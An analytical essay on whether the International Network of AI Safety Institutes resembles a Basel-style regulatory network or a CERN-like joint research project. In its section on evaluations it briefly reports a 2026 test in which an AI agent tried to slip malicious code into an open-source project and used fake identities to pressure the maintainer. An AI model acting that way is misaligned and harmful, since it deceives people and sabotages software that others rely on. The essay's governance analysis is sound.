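# Is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes a regulatory network, a joint research project or neither?

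## The network and the institutions that scholars proposed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union that test advanced AI systems. Its members first met in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. In 2023, before the network existed, scholars listed international institutions that advanced AI might need, including a body to coordinate national regulation and a large shared project for safety research. The network's members do some of the work of both, so it is not obvious whether the network is either one.

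### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The term includes bodies without "safety" in their names. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three are government bodies that rely on technical specialists, deal with the safety of the most capable models rather than AI policy at large, and have no regulatory powers. The institutes do research, contribute to standards, and cooperate with companies and other governments. Evaluations are central to all of this work.

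An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, or of how it behaves. Take a test for "closed-domain hallucination". The tester gives a model a passage of text and a question about it, then checks whether the answer contains anything that the passage does not support. After a few hundred passages, the share of answers with invented material is a score, and one can compare it between models. Closed-domain hallucination was one of three topics in the network's first joint trial, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, according to NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024). (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's measurement agency.)

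Other evaluations cover more serious risks. By 2024 the British institute was testing whether models could help with cyber-attacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, whether they could carry out long sequences of actions on their own, and whether users could talk them out of their safeguards. Testers often loosen a model's restrictions to find out the most it can do. They may weaken its safeguards and give it software tools and an open internet connection (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). This can be dangerous. In July 2026 an AI agent that the British institute was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and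 were not actively watching it.

A typical institute cannot order a company to delay a release or strengthen its safeguards after a bad test result, so what happens next is mostly up to others. The British institute has no legal power to compel access to models and relies on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Araujo and colleagues see some advantage in this weakness, since it kept the institutes small and out of political fights. They also think that government status gives an institute some leverage, because a company that refuses voluntary testing may face tougher rules as a result.

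The EU's AI Office is the exception. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and evaluates general-purpose models as part of that job. The think tank Centre for Future Generations argued in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the office is not an AI safety institute at all. Still, the office is one of the network's ten members, so at least one member is a regulator in the full sense. This makes the comparison with regulatory bodies somewhat plausible at first.

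### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

The institutional model came from Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to study the most advanced AI models, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, around the time of the international AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent, announcing the change in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States announced an institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024.

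At the next summit, in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the European Union expressed an ambition to develop an international network of such bodies in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, adopted on 21 May 2024. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the network at the same summit. The US departments of commerce and state hosted its members' first meeting in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024, with the American institute as first chair. In their *Mission Statement* (2024), the members called the network a "forum" and chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion, which meant helping countries with less capacity.

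The membership differs from the list of Seoul signatories. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted Germany and Italy as potential members at the time of the Seoul summit. Neither joined, and Germany decided to create an institute only in June 2026. Kenya joined although it was not a signatory. China, which had attended the Bletchley Park summit, was conspicuously absent, as Silicon UK noted in *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024). India is not a member either, although it has an institute by Wählisch's count. The British institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows that the membership had not changed when the network met in Seoul in July 2026.

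| Member | Body | Place in government or origin |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI safety institute | National government body |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | National institute with its own federal budget |
| European Union | AI Office | Part of the European Commission; enforces the AI Act |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | National body for evaluation and security |
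| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry |
| Kenya | AI safety institute | National government body |
| Republic of Korea | AI Safety Institute | National institute with a research programme |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, at first the AI Safety Institute | Part of the Cabinet Office |
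| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), until June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute | Part of NIST, in the commerce department |

The institutes have similar names but differ in budget, staff and role. In 2024 the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development itself, and Araujo and colleagues expected it to draw on other institutes' evaluations. Some institutes have also moved within government. The British institute began in the science department, and the UK government transferred it to the Cabinet Office in 2026, as set out in its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

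### Two catalogues of institutions from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, provides a useful set of alternatives to compare with the network. It first identifies eight functions that might need to be carried out across borders, then groups them into four models of institutions that could perform them.

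| Function | What the work consists of | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | Understanding, evaluating and reducing dangerous or unreliable behaviour in AI systems | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Giving states a shared picture of what AI may bring | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | Building the most advanced systems | Frontier AI Collaborative |
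| Distribute and enable access | Opening such systems to more countries, with education and infrastructure | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Set safety norms and standards | Writing guidelines for development, deployment and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Support implementation of standards | Helping states and companies to apply the guidelines | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
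| Monitor compliance | Audits, evaluations, certificates and licences | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control inputs | Managing or tracking models, computing power and data | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

One can classify an institution by finding its functions in the table and seeing which model they match. A body that gave a large staff of researchers computing power and access to companies' models would be an AI Safety Project, similar to the particle physics laboratory CERN. A body that wrote standards for national regulators and helped them implement those standards would be an Advanced AI Governance Organization, similar to the Basel Committee, where central banks and banking supervisors agree international standards. Ho and colleagues also marked which functions serve which aims. For harmonising regulation, they marked "yes" for two of the eight functions, setting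 standards and supporting their implementation, and "no" for the rest, so a body could qualify as a coordinator of regulation without employing inspectors.

The method gives a mixed answer for the network's four areas of work. Research belongs in the first row. Guidance looks like standard-setting, at least if anyone treats it as a standard. Inclusion partly resembles the access row, but the members offer information and testing tools, while the row covers access to AI systems themselves. Testing, which is most of what the institutes do, is harder to classify. The scheme counts evaluation as safety research when the aim is to understand a system, and as compliance monitoring when the aim is to check the system against a rule. A hallucination score is research if researchers publish it to improve their methods, but the same score is monitoring if a regulator requires it before a product may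 go on sale. Classifying the network's testing therefore requires knowing what depends on the results.

Ho and colleagues did not treat the four models as mutually exclusive, so a network could partly fit two of them. They thought that the Commission and the AI Safety Project would pair naturally, and that the Collaborative would probably also do safety research.

The other catalogue is wider. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed the proposals that other people had made, 49 of them, together with 35 existing or past institutions that the literature commonly cites as precedents and 24 that it mostly overlooks. They sorted these under seven models:

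- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- international joint research
- distributing benefits or access

For each model, they described its functions, gave precedents, summarised the AI proposals that follow it and collected the objections. They listed the AI Safety Project under joint research. They listed the Advanced AI Governance Organization under coordination for its standards and under enforcement for its possible monitoring.

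The longer list separates setting norms from coordinating regulation, unlike the table of eight functions. One of its examples of norm-setting is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which maintains internationally recognised food standards that nobody enforces. A network that published voluntary testing guidance would fit fairly comfortably in that category, but it would have no obvious place among the four models of Ho and colleagues, except as a very weak Governance Organization. Maas and Villalobos also use "international institution" broadly enough to include loose coalitions of states such as the G7, so the network can be compared with older organisations even though it has a mission statement instead of a treaty.

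### Proposals are not forecasts

Both papers describe forms that an institution could take and assess what each would be good for. They do not predict which form governments will adopt, and a form can be a sound proposal even if no government ever adopts it. A paper from 2023 "predicted" the network only in the sense that it described a form the network might turn out to resemble. Ho and colleagues said outright that they were not presenting their grouping as the most promising one. They left open whether an AI Safety Project would be the best way to pursue safety research, because companies might refuse it access to their models and because it might draw safety researchers away from where companies build those models. Maas and Villalobos likewise left the effectiveness of their seven institutional models largely to later research. They did warn that people who propose new institutions often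 underestimate how strongly states now prefer to extend existing norms and bodies, and they noted a shift in US policy from treaties to nonbinding agreements. These observations fit the network rather well, but they concern general trends.

Ho and colleagues came closer to a forecast when they wrote that Britain's proposed Foundation Model Taskforce and a proposed American research institute "could emerge" as a multilateral effort in safety research, or might even build frontier systems. They added that both were at an exploratory stage. The taskforce became the UK's AI Safety Institute, a national body, which a year later joined nine others in the network. The forecast was at most half right, because the multilateral part came about by a different route, and that does not show that the members' research is joint.

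Specialists had not yet settled on a role for the network when it began. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports on an Oxford workshop whose participants thought that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards or coordinate outside testers, and that a network might coordinate any of this work internationally. Each of these roles implies a somewhat different kind of body.

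The network may have become a regulatory network, that is, a standing group of national regulators that agree common standards and each apply them at home under their own powers. It may be a joint research project, in which several states pool money, staff and equipment for one research programme. If it is neither, it is most likely a forum where specialists compare ways of measuring AI. Four questions can help to decide. The first is whether members must carry out anything the network agrees. The second is whether the results of its joint tests lead to decisions about AI products or only to better methods. The third is whether members share money, staff and access to models, which would count in favour of a research project. The fourth is whether the network has enough political support to be a regulatory network or a research project, since regulators need governments willing to bind companies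 and a shared laboratory needs governments willing to pay for it.

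## The case that it is an early regulatory network

A regulatory network can work without legal powers. The usual example is the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks but cannot give orders to a bank or a government. Virtually every country with internationally active banks still introduced the Committee's first capital rule. If the network of AI safety institutes is starting to develop in a similar way, its lack of authority today is only weak evidence against calling it an early regulatory network. The case therefore depends on how well the comparison with Basel holds.

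### How the Basel Committee turns agreements into national rules

In 1974 Bankhaus Herstatt, a German bank, collapsed after bad bets on the dollar. Banks that had already paid it in German marks did not receive the dollars it owed them. At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set up what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, according to the committee's own history. In *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* (2011), the economist Charles Goodhart found that the governors worried most about Herstatt, the currency markets and international flows of capital. They discussed how to keep banks solvent and liquid, starting from a summary of countries' existing rules and supervisory practices.

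The committee first met in February 1975 and that year issued a paper that became known as the Concordat. The paper contained principles for sharing responsibility between home and host supervisors, so that no bank's foreign branch would go unsupervised. A German bank's branch in New York, for example, has a home supervisor in Germany and a host supervisor in the United States.

The committee's legal position is still weak. Under the Basel Committee's charter, it has no formal authority above that of states, and "its decisions do not have legal force". *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* describes its standards as informal law: the charter is not a treaty, the committee has no legal personality, and yet countries inside and outside the membership adopt what it writes. A standard now gets from a draft to a national rule in five steps:

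1. Experts from the member bodies do the technical work, and the committee publishes a draft for comment, normally for 90 days.
2. The committee approves the final text by consensus. Each member sends a senior official who has the authority to commit their institution.
3. For major decisions, the committee seeks the endorsement of the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee it.
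4. Each member puts the standard into domestic rules through its own procedures, by a deadline that the committee has set. The standard is a minimum, so a country may be stricter.
5. The committee tracks whether members have met the deadline, and members review each other's rules to see whether they match the standard.

The systematic reviews began only in 2012. By 2016 the committee had examined the risk-based capital rules of every member jurisdiction, and many of them brought their rules closer to the standard during the review. Reviewers cannot fine anyone, but they can embarrass a country's officials by publishing a finding that the country has departed from a standard those officials approved.

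This arrangement depends on goodwill. In *The Basel consensus is cracking*, Howard Davies (2025) observed that central bankers all want a stable financial system but that few would say they favour costly and intrusive supervision.

### A worked example: the 8% rule

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners have at stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. In the early 1980s, as Latin American countries struggled with their debts, the committee feared that the largest banks held too little capital while their risks grew. National requirements also differed, which gave banks in lenient countries a competitive advantage. American officials were particularly concerned about Japanese banks.

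In July 1988 the committee released the Basel Capital Accord. Banks were to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. To find that figure, one multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its risk, adds up the results and takes 8% of the total. Suppose that government bonds have a weight of 0%, home mortgages 50% and loans to companies 100%:

| Asset | Amount (millions) | Weight | Risk-weighted amount (millions) |
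|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 300 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Loans to companies | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 500 |

This bank needs 40 million in capital. If it has only 35 million, its ratio is 7% and it breaks the rule. It can raise another 5 million from investors or take less risk. Moving 62.5 million from company loans into government bonds would reduce its risk-weighted assets to 437.5 million, and 8% of that is 35 million.

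Suppose a second country also requires 8% but gives mortgages a weight of 20%. The original bank's risk-weighted assets would be 380 million there, so it would need 30.4 million and would pass with its 35 million. Both countries would have an 8% rule, but the common percentage is useful only if they also agree on how to measure risk. Reaching that agreement was a large part of the committee's work in the 1980s.

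In the 1990s the committee began letting banks use their own models for some of the calculations, and the measurement problem returned. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the committee found a worrying degree of variation in the results, and its 2017 reforms limited how far a bank's own models could reduce the capital it had to hold.

### The theory of government networks

In *A New World Order* (2004), the American international law scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that the parts of a state increasingly deal directly with their foreign counterparts, so that bank supervisors work with bank supervisors and judges with judges. On the traditional view, a state deals with other states as a single actor, mainly through its foreign ministry. Slaughter called the direct links government networks, and the Basel Committee was one of her examples.

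Slaughter distinguished networks of regulators by what they do. In an information network, officials exchange experience and techniques. In an enforcement network, they help each other pursue lawbreakers across borders, for instance by sharing evidence. In a harmonisation network, they bring their rules into line with a common standard, usually because a treaty or an agreement between governments authorises them to. None of this requires a central authority, because the members already have powers at home and care about their reputation. An official who ignores an agreement has to face the same colleagues at the next meeting. She took seriously the worry that specialists might settle public policy among themselves, out of sight of legislatures.

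Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for AI in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They argue that many overlapping groups can cope with a fast-moving technology better than one central body, because if one group stalls, the others carry on. Their example is a Japanese proposal to the G7 in 2016, which led to AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The G20 then used those principles as a basis for its own declaration. They expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies.

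On Slaughter's account, the institutes already form a government network, most obviously an information network. This gives the regulatory reading only limited support, because national statistical offices that meet to compare survey methods would also count as an information network, and nobody would call them regulators. The claim that the institutes are becoming a regulatory network needs evidence that they are moving towards harmonised rules.

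### What Ho and colleagues proposed

Ho and colleagues proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization with two objectives, one of which is to spread AI regulation internationally and harmonise it. Common standards would save each national regulator from working out which safety rules it needs, and would put pressure on governments without such rules to adopt some. Companies would face fewer conflicts between national regimes. The organization's help in applying the standards could matter a good deal if future laws restrict the supply of powerful AI to places with inadequate rules.

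The other objective is to monitor compliance, in case states are tempted to undercut each other. The mildest method is self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) go further and check whether countries have adopted good rules. More intrusively, inspectors might look for large data centres and visit them, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive.

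They saw three obstacles:

- **Speed.** International standard-setting is slow, while AI changes quickly and unpredictably. They suggested that the organisation might have to work with expert bodies that move faster.
- **Participation.** States need a reason to join. One could make access to AI technology or computing power conditional on membership, or restrict imports of AI from countries without a certificate, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification.
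- **Scope.** Billions of people already use AI, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be widely available. It is hard to decide which systems an international body should deal with.

The remark about speed suggests that the institutes could serve as the fast expert body without being the organisation itself. Another institution could turn their methods into rules.

Ho and colleagues also predicted, cautiously, that aligned countries might form "governance clubs". A club can make decisions more easily, but it may then find it harder to bring in other countries. The network fits this prediction fairly well, since most of its ten members are American allies and China is absent. However, its membership is weak evidence that it is an early regulatory network, because allies would also be a natural starting point for sharing research or discussing test methods.

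The paper's main precedents for the organisation are ICAO, the IAEA and FATF. Basel is not among them, and it is also missing from the examples of policy coordination in *International AI Institutions*, the wider catalogue from 2023. The comparison with Basel came from elsewhere. Pablo Hernández de Cos, while he chaired the Basel Committee, recommended financial regulation as a blueprint for dealing with AI, as Verdict reported. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* points to Basel and FATF as models because their standards were not voluntary in practice: national regulators enforced the capital rules, and countries that ignored FATF risked a financial blacklist. (It wrongly credits the G7 with creating the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis.)

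*Macro-Prudential AI Governance (2026)* has the most detailed version, with AI counterparts for six mechanisms of Basel III, the banking standards that followed the crisis. One of these mechanisms is extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom. Regulators decide the amount partly from a public indicator, the gap between a country's credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend. The AI counterpart of that indicator would be an index of how fast the leading companies' models are improving and whether any model had crossed a danger threshold in an evaluation. A coordinating body would have to respond publicly to the index, but it could decide what to require.

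Hernández de Cos was speaking about AI in general, Brookings was addressing the G7, and the 2026 paper is about rules for AI companies, so applying the comparison to a network of testing institutes needs a separate argument.

### The argument for an early Basel

The institutes' network was only two years old in November 2026, so its lack of a counterpart to the Basel Committee's 1988 accord is weak evidence about what it will eventually become. The Basel Committee took thirteen years from its first meeting to agree the accord's 8% capital rule, and another twenty-four to start systematic peer reviews. In 1977, two years after that first meeting, it was still a forum in which officials compared supervisory practices and had agreed some principles about who should supervise what.

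The 8% rule also makes the institutes' technical work look more relevant to regulation. Suppose several governments want developers to add safeguards to any model that completes more than 20% of a set of cyber-attack tasks. One institute gives the model software tools and ten attempts at each task, and it scores 30%. Another allows one attempt without tools, and the same model scores 12%. The difference comes from capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows the most a model can do. As with the mortgage weights, the governments have a common threshold, but the model is over it in one country and under it in another. They would have to agree on elicitation before the threshold could work. The network has started on this problem. According to the AI Security Institute, the guidance for outside evaluators that the network completed in July 2026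 includes elicitation among its subjects.

Several authors have urged the institutes to go further and write standards. The fullest proposal is by Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. The established route for AI standards is a joint committee of two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), to which countries send national delegations. It is slow, and it typically revises a standard only every five years. Fort compared it with two groups in which the institutes would have a larger role:

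| Who would write the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The countries that signed the Seoul Declaration of 2024, through the institutes' network | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| The ISO and IEC committee, with the institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low |

In the first arrangement, the institutes would agree harmonised standards for themselves. Fort thought this suited standards for testing and for companies' safety procedures, including common thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The arrangement has low legitimacy because the members are mostly rich allies, and China in particular might reject their standards. But other countries might copy the standards anyway, and the institutes could later submit them to the ISO and IEC committee. Ebers and Rizvi (2025),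 in *Promoting responsible AI standards*, also thought the network was the right forum, but wanted the standards to be voluntary.

A voluntary standard can still gain legal force. As Fort points out, lawmakers can refer to one in a regulation, and companies under that regulation then have to follow it. The institutes could therefore write standards that lawmakers make binding on companies, without becoming regulators themselves.

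The other common proposal is mutual recognition, an arrangement under which one country accepts another's test results without repeating the test. The Future Society (2024) proposed it in *Safer together*, shortly before the network's first meeting. If the Japanese institute had tested a model, the Canadian one could rely on the result, which would save public money and spare the developer a second round of testing. Kerry and colleagues also list the institutes' recognition of each other's work among the ways to make national AI policies compatible. Companies have an interest in this too. Microsoft's *Global Governance* names "regulatory interoperability" as one of three outcomes the company wants from international AI governance.

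For mutual recognition to work, the institutes would need to use comparable methods and trust each other's competence. They would also have to settle what happens when a developer releases a new version of a model after testing. These are typical problems for a regulatory network, and members would probably need regular staff to handle them. *Safer together* recommends a secretariat, which could rotate among the members, stay in one country or sit inside an international organisation such as the OECD. Basel's secretariat sits inside the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, and most of the secretariat's professional staff are on loan from the committee's members.

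All of these are recommendations, and most date from before the network had done much. They make it plausible that the institutes could develop as Basel did, but they are not evidence that the members have chosen to.

### Basel's members were already regulators

The main objection is that most AI safety institutes lack the powers that the Basel Committee's members already had in 1975. The Committee consists of central banks and organisations with direct authority over banks, so its members could use information even when they were only exchanging it. A supervisor who learned from a foreign colleague that a bank was in trouble could act at home, and the Concordat divided up responsibilities that the members already had. When AI safety institutes exchange information about a dangerous model, they usually become better informed but cannot act on what they learn.

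The proposals for a larger role run into the same difficulty. Fort acknowledged that most of the institutes, including the British one, would need wider mandates and more staff before they could set standards together, and that getting these would depend mainly on political will. Mutual recognition is valuable in most regulated industries because a company must pass a test before it can sell its product, and recognition lets one test count in several countries. But where testing is voluntary, a foreign result has no legal requirement to satisfy. The institutes would still save some work by accepting each other's results, but research groups also save work when they trust another laboratory's data.

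The powers may come later. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

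New regulators would not necessarily strengthen the network, though. A FINRA-style body would be separate from CAISI, the American member, which might go on measuring models while the new body worked with its foreign counterparts outside the network. An existing network of regulators could also start coordinating AI regulation first. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned that many jurisdictions have no effective procedures for managing the release of frontier models, as PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports. The board is considering what it can do within its own mandate (FSB, 2026).

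A treaty could give the network powers directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)* proposes one under which a network of institutes would oversee audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Those powers would go far beyond those of the Basel Committee, which has never been able to close a bank. A regulatory network of the Basel type only needs each member, or a regulator working with it, to be able to act in its own country.

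The objection weakens the Basel precedent but does not rule out the network becoming regulatory. Banking regulators had their powers before they agreed on common standards. The institutes would have to agree on methods first and hope that governments then create regulators who use them. This could happen, especially as governments become more worried about frontier models, but Basel's history offers little reason to expect it. Calling the network "early" also should not excuse its missing features indefinitely, since one could describe almost any forum of officials as a regulator in its first years.

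### What the network would need

Basel's procedures suggest what to look for. The features in this table would distinguish a young regulatory network from a group of specialists who compare methods:

| Feature | In the Basel Committee | In a regulatory network for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authority at home | Members supervise banks or are central banks | Members regulate AI developers, or have a fixed arrangement with a national body that does |
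| Delegates who can commit | Senior officials with authority to bind their institutions | Delegates who can promise that their country will apply a standard |
| A standard one can fail | Capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets | A named test, an agreed way to run it and a result that triggers a duty |
| A commitment to adopt | Members put standards into domestic rules by a deadline | The same |
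| Review | Members examine each other's rules and publish the findings | Members check each other's rules and how their institutes run the tests |

The members could become a regulatory network without a treaty or legally binding decisions, because the Basel Committee has managed without either. A secretariat would help, but a research forum could have one too. The members would not all have to change at once. A few with regulatory powers could begin to apply common standards while the others only advised, although it would then be more accurate to call those few the regulatory network.

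Peer review could also come later, as it did in banking. It is harder to have a regulatory network without members that have authority at home and a commitment to adopt the standards. If several members promised each other to make developers pass a test that the network had designed, and then did so, it would be largely right to call the network regulatory, even if it still called itself a forum.

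## The case that it is the start of a joint research project

The network could be an early version of a joint research project even though the institutes lack regulatory authority, because such a project needs no power over companies. It does need resources that several states share. The closest proposal is the AI Safety Project of 2023, modelled on CERN and on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France.

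### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues imagined an institution with a great deal of computing power, engineers who can run large experiments, and access to advanced AI models through agreements with the leading developers. It would recruit the world's best researchers in AI, AI safety and related fields to work together on making advanced systems more reliable and harder to misuse.

Testing models for unreliable behaviour and dangerous capabilities, which the institutes already do, would be a fairly small part of the joint research programme. Researchers would also develop training methods that make such behaviour rarer, and procedures for deploying a system safely, including how to monitor it and what to do after an accident.

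CERN and ITER are intergovernmental, but Ho and colleagues thought the Project need not be. Much of the expertise in AI safety is in companies and civil society, and they wanted the Project to make use of it. The network's members, by contrast, are all public bodies.

One reason to share safety research is that it is a public good, so governments and companies may spend too little on it. Suppose a method for detecting hidden dangerous abilities in a model costs 100 million to develop and is worth 30 million to each of ten countries. The total benefit is 300 million, but no country would pay 100 million for a benefit of 30 million. If each pays 10 million, each comes out 20 million ahead. But a country would gain even more by letting the other nine pay and reading the published results for free. Fixed contributions are one way to stop countries from waiting for others to fund the work.

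Ho and colleagues also hoped that the Project's prestige and equipment would attract researchers who would not otherwise work on AI safety. Because views of AI risk differ around the world, they expected the push for the Project to come from those already worried about the risk, such as the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would eventually have to broaden so that developers everywhere would recognise the research and use it. The Project would publish its safety findings, but it could license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to member states, which would give states another reason to join.

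### What the members of CERN and ITER share

CERN and ITER each have a founding treaty, agreed shares of the cost, a site, and equipment that belongs to the project.

| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Field | High-energy particle physics | Nuclear fusion |
| Founding document | Convention of July 1953 | Agreement of November 2006 |
| Members | 25 states | The EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States |
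| Shares of the cost | Based on national income | 45.6% for the EU, about 9.1% for each of the others |
| Main form of contribution | Money | Components, systems and buildings |
| Site | Geneva | Cadarache, in southern France |
| Common equipment | Particle accelerators | One fusion reactor |

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a council of member states runs the organisation, and each state has one vote. The council approves the research programmes, adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority and appoints the director-general. A state loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current and previous years, unless the council accepts that it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. CERN's staff work for the organisation and may not take instructions from any government, including their own.

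CERN set its member states' total contributions for 2026 at 1,232 million Swiss francs. Germany pays the most, 252 million or 20.4%, followed by the United Kingdom with 15.1% and France with 13.0%. Estonia pays about 2 million. Britain's share alone, 186 million francs, is more than the roughly £100 million that Britain's AI safety institute had in 2024. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), its budget paid for the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff in 2025. CERN also had 1,235 fellows and graduates, and 12,639 "users", mostly researchers from other institutions who come for the accelerators and the data.

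ITER's seven partners signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). They put little money into a common account, and about nine-tenths of what they contribute is finished parts of the reactor and its buildings, according to ITER. Each partner has a domestic agency with its own staff and budget, which orders the parts from industry and delivers them to the site. Partners may also recommend staff for the central organisation, according to ITER's *Status of Organization*. Every partner receives all the scientific results and intellectual property, whatever its share of the cost.

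ITER shows that a joint project can leave most money and staff under national control. Similarly, one AI safety institute could supply computing time, another write test tasks and a third lend engineers. But ITER's partners build parts to a common design, and each part is of little use without the others. For the network to be a joint project, the institutes' contributions would have to fit together in a similar way.

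### The obstacles that Ho and colleagues foresaw

Access to models is probably the more serious of the two obstacles. Researchers need to work with advanced models, but developers have good reasons to keep outsiders away from them. Someone could copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it without permission. They could also train an imitation on the model's answers, or learn enough about its design and training to build a similar one. Any of these could cost the developer a great deal of money and give more people access to dangerous technology.

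Ho and colleagues suggested that the Project could restrict its membership, keep sensitive information in separate compartments, control how each researcher uses a model and review work internally. Other scientists would still need to be able to check the results. However, restricting membership conflicts with the broad participation the Project would need later. Ho (2023) added in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* that it might be hard to get access from every relevant developer. If one company refuses, researchers can still study the others' models, but they may miss a danger found only in that company's model.

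How much access researchers need depends on what they are studying. Ho and colleagues thought that work on evaluations and red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful behaviour) could proceed effectively through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model and receive answers. A researcher can measure how often a model completes a set of hacking tasks by sending it the tasks and counting the successes. But a researcher studying whether the model recognises that it is being tested may want to look for signs of this in its internal calculations. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, requires the model's weights and design. Ho and colleagues noted that it may not require the newest model, so developers could share an older, less sensitive one.

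The distinction helps the case for the network, since its members specialise in evaluations and can do a useful part of the Project's work without solving the hardest access problem. But it helps somewhat less than it first appears to, because testers often weaken a model's safeguards, which an ordinary API does not usually allow. They can do this themselves if the developer has released the weights, as Meta did with Llama, but some evaluations of closed models still require the developer's cooperation.

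The other obstacle is that the Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Researchers inside a company can see how its systems work and may understand their problems better. The company also needs people who can recognise a danger before a system is released. Ho and colleagues proposed giving company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles in the Project. They also thought the problem might shrink if safety became a profession separate from research and development.

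A network of existing institutes largely avoids this problem because it can use researchers governments already employ. Each institute competes with companies for staff, but it would do so without a network too. In this respect, the network is a cautious version of the Project. It takes few people away from the companies, but it does not bring the best researchers together in one place.

### Whether AI safety has a goal to organise around

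Some proposals for large research projects are modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, Samuel Hammond wants the US government to build models far more powerful than companies can afford, including possibly dangerous ones. He thinks this is the only way to learn what such models can do years before they become economical.

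Kaushik and Korda rejected this kind of project in a 2023 Vox article, *Panic about overhyped AI risk*. According to the summary in *International AI Institutions*, they thought that no large government programme could massively accelerate safety research. They also thought the comparison with the Manhattan Project was wrong, because that project had a single goal, whereas in AI safety "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" of what the goal means and how to reach it.

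This is a strong objection to a project that promises to "solve" AI safety. Physicists could tell whether a bomb had exploded. ITER also has a measurable target. Its reactor should produce some 500 megawatts of fusion power for around seven minutes at a time, according to Fusion for Energy, the EU's agency for the project. There is no comparable test for whether AI is safe. A director with a large budget would have to choose between research programmes whose supporters disagree about what the problem is, and could easily choose badly.

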